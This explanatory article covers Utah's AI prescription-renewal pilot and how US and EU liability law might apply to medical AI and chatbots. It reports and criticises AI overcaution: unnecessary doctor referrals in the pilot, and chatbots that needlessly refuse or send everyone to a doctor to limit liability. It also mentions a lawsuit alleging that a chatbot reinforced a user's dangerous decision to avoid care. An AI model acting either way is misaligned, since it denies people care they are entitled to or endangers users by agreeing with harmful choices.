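Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases in the first five months. Doctronic's reviewing doctors agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations and asked for more information in the rest, which went to a second doctor. In 97 percent, at least one of the two doctors found renewal appropriate.

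As the procedure is described, second opinions could only raise the 97 percent approval figure. Out of every 1,000 recommended renewals, the first doctor approved about 910. A second doctor reviewed only the other 90 and approved about 60, leaving 30 that neither approved. If second doctors had also reviewed the 910 and questioned 5 percent of them, about 45 more renewals would have been disputed.

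The doctors also judged many renewals on information the AI had gathered, which may not have been enough. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) cites a *JAMA Internal Medicine* commentary in which Jaiswal and colleagues found no public evidence that the system can access a patient's laboratory results or doctors' notes. Some medicines on the list, such as levothyroxine for the thyroid, need blood tests to be used safely. Jaiswal and colleagues warn that "rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see". If the reviewing doctor can't see the results either, even the first phase may fail the draft's requirement that reviewers have enough information.

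The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered this problem in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), which examined whether the pilot should require access to patients' existing health records. The State of Utah's slides for the board later listed improved record requirements among the changes to the pilot.

The AI was also often too cautious. It referred 28 percent of cases to a doctor, who considered 31 percent of those referrals unnecessary. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* quotes the state as calling overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That would spare some patients a wait, but the company would need to show that the AI would not also approve more renewals that a doctor should have stopped.

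Nonalgorithmic reports that the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests from January through September, citing later figures obtained by the Utah Investigative Journalism Project. This seems inconsistent with a 72 percent renewal rate, unless many requests ended before the AI made a recommendation. Reviewers flagged safety concerns in 13 renewals where both doctors disagreed with the AI. If all 13 were among the completed requests, they made up more than 2 percent of the total. Ten volunteer clinicians are now reviewing the company's figures, but no official auditor is.

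In an early status report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said that nobody had reported a serious safety incident, but it also had no robust evidence of benefit yet. According to slides from the board's working group, also published by the State of Utah, there is no standard way to report near misses or harm from clinical AI. A patient whose thyroid dose has been slightly wrong for six months may just feel tired and is unlikely to report it.

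So far the pilot shows that an AI system can prepare renewals that a company's own doctors usually approve, but not what would happen without those doctors. Supporters are right that AI renewal should be compared with ordinary care, in which some patients run out of medicine because they can't get an appointment. That would take a trial comparing blood tests, missed doses and hospital visits among patients who renewed through Doctronic and patients who renewed as usual.

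Utah has also approved pilots by Legion Health, which renews psychiatric prescriptions, and Nolla Health, which may diagnose mild acne and treat it with approved creams. Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, had warned of this kind of "scope creep". She told Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that most of the medicines in Doctronic's pilot are low-risk, but that approving one use of AI can quickly lead to a much larger role than anyone planned.

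### What an injured patient must prove

US law gives an injured patient three main routes to compensation.

| Claim | Usual defendant | What the patient must prove |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Negligence | Anyone who owed the patient reasonable care | A duty, a failure to take reasonable care, and an injury caused by that failure |
| Product liability | The maker or seller of a product | A defect in its manufacture, design or warnings, and an injury caused by that defect |
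| Malpractice | A doctor, nurse or hospital | A professional relationship, care below the standard of a reasonable professional, and an injury caused by it |

The lawsuit by the Florida pastor who alleges that ChatGPT reinforced his decision to stay at home illustrates the difficulty of these claims. For negligence, he would have to persuade a court that OpenAI owed him a duty and that a careful developer would have built a chatbot that urged him to get help. In many states, a design claim would require him to identify a reasonable alternative design, such as a model that keeps recommending care when a user resists. A warning claim would fail if a better warning would not have changed his mind. Malpractice fits his case least well because no licensed professional was treating him.

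OpenAI has an obvious defence in its terms, which disclaim diagnosis and treatment and cap its liability. The company could also argue that the user had already made up his mind and ignored people who urged him to go to hospital. But many US courts refuse to enforce terms that excuse gross negligence, and a jury may think that a company that promotes its chatbot for health questions should expect people to follow its answers.

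Proving causation may be the biggest obstacle for claimants, who usually have to show that the injury would more likely than not have been avoided without the defendant's fault. Suppose 100 people with blood clots are inclined to stay at home, a chatbot agrees with them, and all 100 stay and are injured. Without the chatbot, 40 would have gone to hospital in time to avoid injury, so the chatbot caused 40 injuries. If nobody can tell which 40, each claimant can show only a 40 percent chance that the chatbot caused their injury, and all 100 lose. If the chatbot had caused 60 of the injuries, all 100 claimants could win, and the developer would pay for 40 injuries it didn't cause. Some states soften this rule in malpractice cases by allowing compensation for a lost chance of recovery.

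A patient injured by a prescription that Doctronic renewed would have a doctor to sue. Utah's office says that every prescription goes out under a licensed physician's name, and that the company must carry malpractice insurance or set aside its own funds to cover claims. However, the physician may have approved the system's protocol without seeing that patient's request. A patient who sees a doctor's name on the label could reasonably believe a doctor had considered their case, and so trust the renewal more than they should.

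The pilot's contracts make it harder for an injured patient to pursue a claim. Mello explains in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) that Utah agreed not to enforce its unprofessional conduct laws against Doctronic while the company keeps to its agreement. That promise binds only the state, so patients can still sue. But Jaiswal and colleagues, as reported by Nonalgorithmic, found that Doctronic's terms of service deny any doctor–patient relationship, cap damages and require individual arbitration. They also found that Utah had exempted the company from the usual requirement to keep medical records and let patients see them. A patient might need those records to prove what went wrong.

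Utah's office says that its agreements forbid companies from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm, and the slides for the board list changes to the terms "to clarify liability". A cap on liability may not count as a broad disclaimer, or the company may have changed the terms since Jaiswal and colleagues read them. Arbitration also usually happens in private, so other patients and doctors would learn little about which renewals went wrong. Public court rulings are scarce too. Mello told Stanford Law School that the courts have not worked out who is liable, "mostly because they have not been asked to yet".

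### Whether a chatbot's answer is a product

Product liability law developed for things like ladders and drugs, and courts have been reluctant to apply it to information. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms to decide what to eat. A US appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product and that the publisher had no duty to check them. The court distinguished books from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as tools. It suggested that software that fails to work as designed might also be a product.

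A medical chatbot resembles both the book and the chart, because it produces sentences as an author does, but a traveller uses it more like an instrument to find out what is wrong with her leg. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against the company behind Character.AI, a companion chatbot, over a teenager's suicide. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed. In a health case, a complaint that the chatbot did not ask about danger signs sounds more like a claim about design than a complaint that it gave a false fact about migraine.

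A separate defence comes from Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 US law that protects online services from being treated as the publisher of information that others provided. It normally protects a search engine that links to a page with a dangerous cancer cure, but it is unsettled whether it protects a chatbot. A developer could argue that the model only recombines what other people wrote, but Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the law, have said it was not meant to cover generative AI.

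Wyden and Cox seem right about most medical answers. When a chatbot tells the traveller that her calf is probably strained, nobody else has written that sentence about her. The Munich court reasoned similarly about Google's AI Overviews, and although its ruling does not bind American judges, the same reasoning applies to American cases. Immunity is more plausible when a chatbot quotes a package leaflet word for word. Protecting quotations but not the chatbot's own claims would give developers a reason to show sources that users can check. It might also tempt them to have the chatbot quote a leaflet when it should ask about the user's symptoms.

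### The European directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive classifies software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, even if the manufacturer supplies them free as part of its business. Injured people must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but they do not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. Damage includes medically recognised harm to psychological health.

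The directive also lets a court order the company to disclose relevant evidence if a claimant presents a plausible case. If the technology's complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, but the claimant shows that a defect or a causal link is likely, the court presumes it and the company has to rebut the presumption. This would help a patient who can show that a chatbot dismissed clear signs of a clot but can't explain why the model did so.

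A company can't use its contract to escape this liability, so a cap like OpenAI's would not help against a claim under the directive. A warning is not a complete defense either, because the directive's preamble says that warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. Manufacturers also remain responsible for defects that arise through software updates under their control, which matters for chatbots whose models change every few months.

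However, the preamble also says that information is not a product. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that recommended applying grated horseradish to the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader who left it on for about three hours had a toxic skin reaction. The court held, under the older directive, that the mistake did not make the newspaper a defective product. A developer could argue that a wrong sentence from its chatbot doesn't make the chatbot defective either. The patient would respond that the chatbot's software generated the advice, whereas the newspaper only printed it, so a dangerous answer is evidence that the software doesn't work safely. The patient has the better argument, but courts have yet to decide the question.

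### Proposals for dividing the cost

Doctors, hospitals and developers each have reasons to want someone else to pay. Since 2019, the AMA's policy has been that developers of autonomous clinical AI are best placed to manage liability for its failures and must accept it, including by carrying insurance. When a mandate to use an AI system prevents doctors from reducing the risk, the AMA wants whoever issued the mandate to be liable. Provider groups also want technology companies held responsible for the safety of their tools. Developers point out that hospitals choose the tool, decide how to use it and know the patients. Developers' contracts often make hospitals responsible for checking the output.

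Both sides are partly right, because developers and hospitals control different risks. Only the developer can retrain a model that misses blood clots, and only the hospital can give a nurse more than 30 seconds to review a draft. If doctors alone paid for injuries, the developer would have less reason to fix the model, but if developers paid the entire cost, hospitals could save money on reviewers without paying for the injuries that resulted.

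Utah's draft assigns liability for injury according to whether a clinician reviews the output. Neither using AI nor declining to use it would in itself breach the standard of care. The law would presume that clinicians who followed a wrong output had met that standard, unless something the system displayed could reasonably have alerted them to the mistake. A patient could rebut the presumption with evidence that a reasonable provider would have noticed the mistake. The presumption would not protect the hospital or developer. Hospitals could not require staff to use the tool as a condition of employment.

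Whoever controls a system that acts before a clinician reviews its output would count as a health care provider and could be sued for malpractice. This covers the developer and anyone else with the "authority or practical ability" to put the system into use, change its settings or switch it off. A patient awarded $1 million could collect the full amount from any one of them, such as a large technology company, even if a small app maker was mostly to blame. The companies would then have to settle their shares between themselves. No mitigation agreement could waive malpractice liability.

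This would spare the patient from having to find out which company to blame, but "practical ability" is very broad. Nonalgorithmic finds nothing in the text to rule out treating a hospital that configures such a system as a controller. A company that licenses its language model to a prescribing app might also count, since it could disable the app by cutting off access. Model developers might respond by banning such uses in their contracts. That would stop careless app makers, but also careful ones who couldn't offer the model developer insurance or evidence of safety.

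US Senator Bill Cassidy's draft PATIENT AI Act, announced on 29 October, would have Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, test paying for AI that performs a clinical function on its own. Such payments could bring care to people who struggle to get it, but they could also encourage clinics to save money by removing the reviewing doctor before anyone has shown that the system is safe without one.

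### How jurors judge doctors who use AI

Under Utah's draft, as under present malpractice law, a jury may have to decide what a reasonable clinician would have noticed. Nonalgorithmic describes two experiments by Bernstein and colleagues that suggest the presence of AI changes that judgement. In the first, 652 adults read about a radiologist who had missed a patient's brain bleed. The share who sided with the patient was 56.3 percent when the case involved no AI and 72.9 percent when an AI system had flagged the bleed.

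The increase is partly reasonable, since a radiologist who has been warned has more reason to look again. But when participants also learned that half of the AI's flags were false alarms, only 48.8 percent sided with the patient, even though the radiologist, the scan and the missed bleed were the same. Participants apparently judged the decision to ignore a flag by how reliable they thought the flag was, and without the false-alarm rate, many seem to have overestimated its reliability.

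In the second experiment, the radiologist read the scan either once, after seeing the AI's flag, or twice, before and after seeing it. About 75 percent of participants sided against the radiologist who read it once, and 53 percent against the one who read it twice. Participants may have taken the first reading as a sign of care, or blamed the radiologist less because two readings had failed to find the bleed. In this case, legal self-protection would encourage good practice, because committing to a judgement before seeing an AI's advice can also reduce over-reliance.

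These participants read a summary instead of sitting through a trial with lawyers and expert witnesses, so the percentages do not predict verdicts. The cases also concerned image-reading software, which either flags a bleed or doesn't, whereas a chatbot may offer five possible diagnoses and a page of reasoning, which makes it harder to say what the doctor ignored. Still, a doctor who hears about these results has a reason to follow AI advice they think is wrong, since overriding a system that proves right looks worse than having had no system.

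Utah's presumption could add to the pressure on clinicians to follow AI outputs, because it would protect a clinician who follows a wrong output but not one who rejects a right one. The second clinician could rely only on the general rule that declining to use AI is not in itself a breach. A more balanced rule would give the same presumption to clinicians who override an output for reasons they recorded at the time. This would protect independent judgement without excusing a doctor who ignored the system out of habit.

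The condition about detectable errors might also lead clinicians who worry about lawsuits to prefer a tool that tells them less. If a tool displays its sources and uncertainty, a patient's lawyer can argue that the doctor should have noticed the problem, whereas a doctor who sees only a confident answer is more likely to keep the presumption. The draft leaves hospitals and developers liable, which gives them a reason to resist tools that hide uncertainty. It could go further by treating the failure to show known uncertainty as evidence of a defective design.

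### How liability changes what chatbots say

A developer that never pays for injuries has little financial reason, apart from its reputation, to make its chatbot express uncertainty. Users like confident answers, so expressing uncertainty may drive customers away. Liability can correct this incentive, but the effect depends on which conduct reduces a developer's liability.

Suppose a warning releases the developer from liability for the answer it accompanies. Let L be what an unflagged wrong answer costs the developer on average in legal claims, w what each warning costs it in annoyed users, and p the probability that the answer is right. The developer saves money by adding a warning whenever

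(1 − p)L > w

Suppose a warning costs a developer 10 cents and saves it $50 in expected liability if the answer is wrong. The developer will then add a warning whenever the chance of error is above 0.2 percent, so even an answer that is 99.5 percent likely to be right would get one. The developer would be legally safer, but users would see warnings almost everywhere and could not tell from them which answers to check. Courts could avoid this by counting a warning in a developer's favor only if the developer had tested whether such warnings help people reject wrong answers while still accepting right ones.

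Liability can also lead developers to make chatbots overly cautious. The law usually makes it easier to sue over harmful advice than over a refusal to advise, so a developer can lower its costs by having its chatbot decline to answer or send everyone to a doctor. Chen and colleagues suspect that fear of liability explains why the chatbot in their Chinese experiment was so cautious about antibiotics and recommended tests so readily. Greater caution would do most harm to people without a regular doctor. Courts can limit this harm by comparing a chatbot's advice with what a careful nurse on a telephone helpline would have said, rather than with a perfect answer. They could also treat needless refusals and wasted visits as evidence of poor design, though few people would sue over them.

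Malpractice rules affect the trust of clinicians more directly. A doctor who is liable for a tool's mistakes has good reason to check its output, and she may stop checking if she is never liable. But if the legal risk is too high, she may refuse to use a tool that would help her patients. Utah's presumption falls between these extremes, and it could work well where hospitals give doctors enough time and developers tell them how often the tool is wrong. In the experiment with the brain bleed, giving jurors the tool's error rate changed the judgement of about a quarter of them.

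Researchers will be able to use the European directive to test some of this. They could ask the same chatbots the same health questions from Paris and from Chicago, before and after December 2026, and count warnings, refusals and errors. If the answers in the two cities stayed similar, the directive may have had no effect, or developers may have changed a single model for everyone. Comparing answers over time would therefore matter as much as comparing them between cities.
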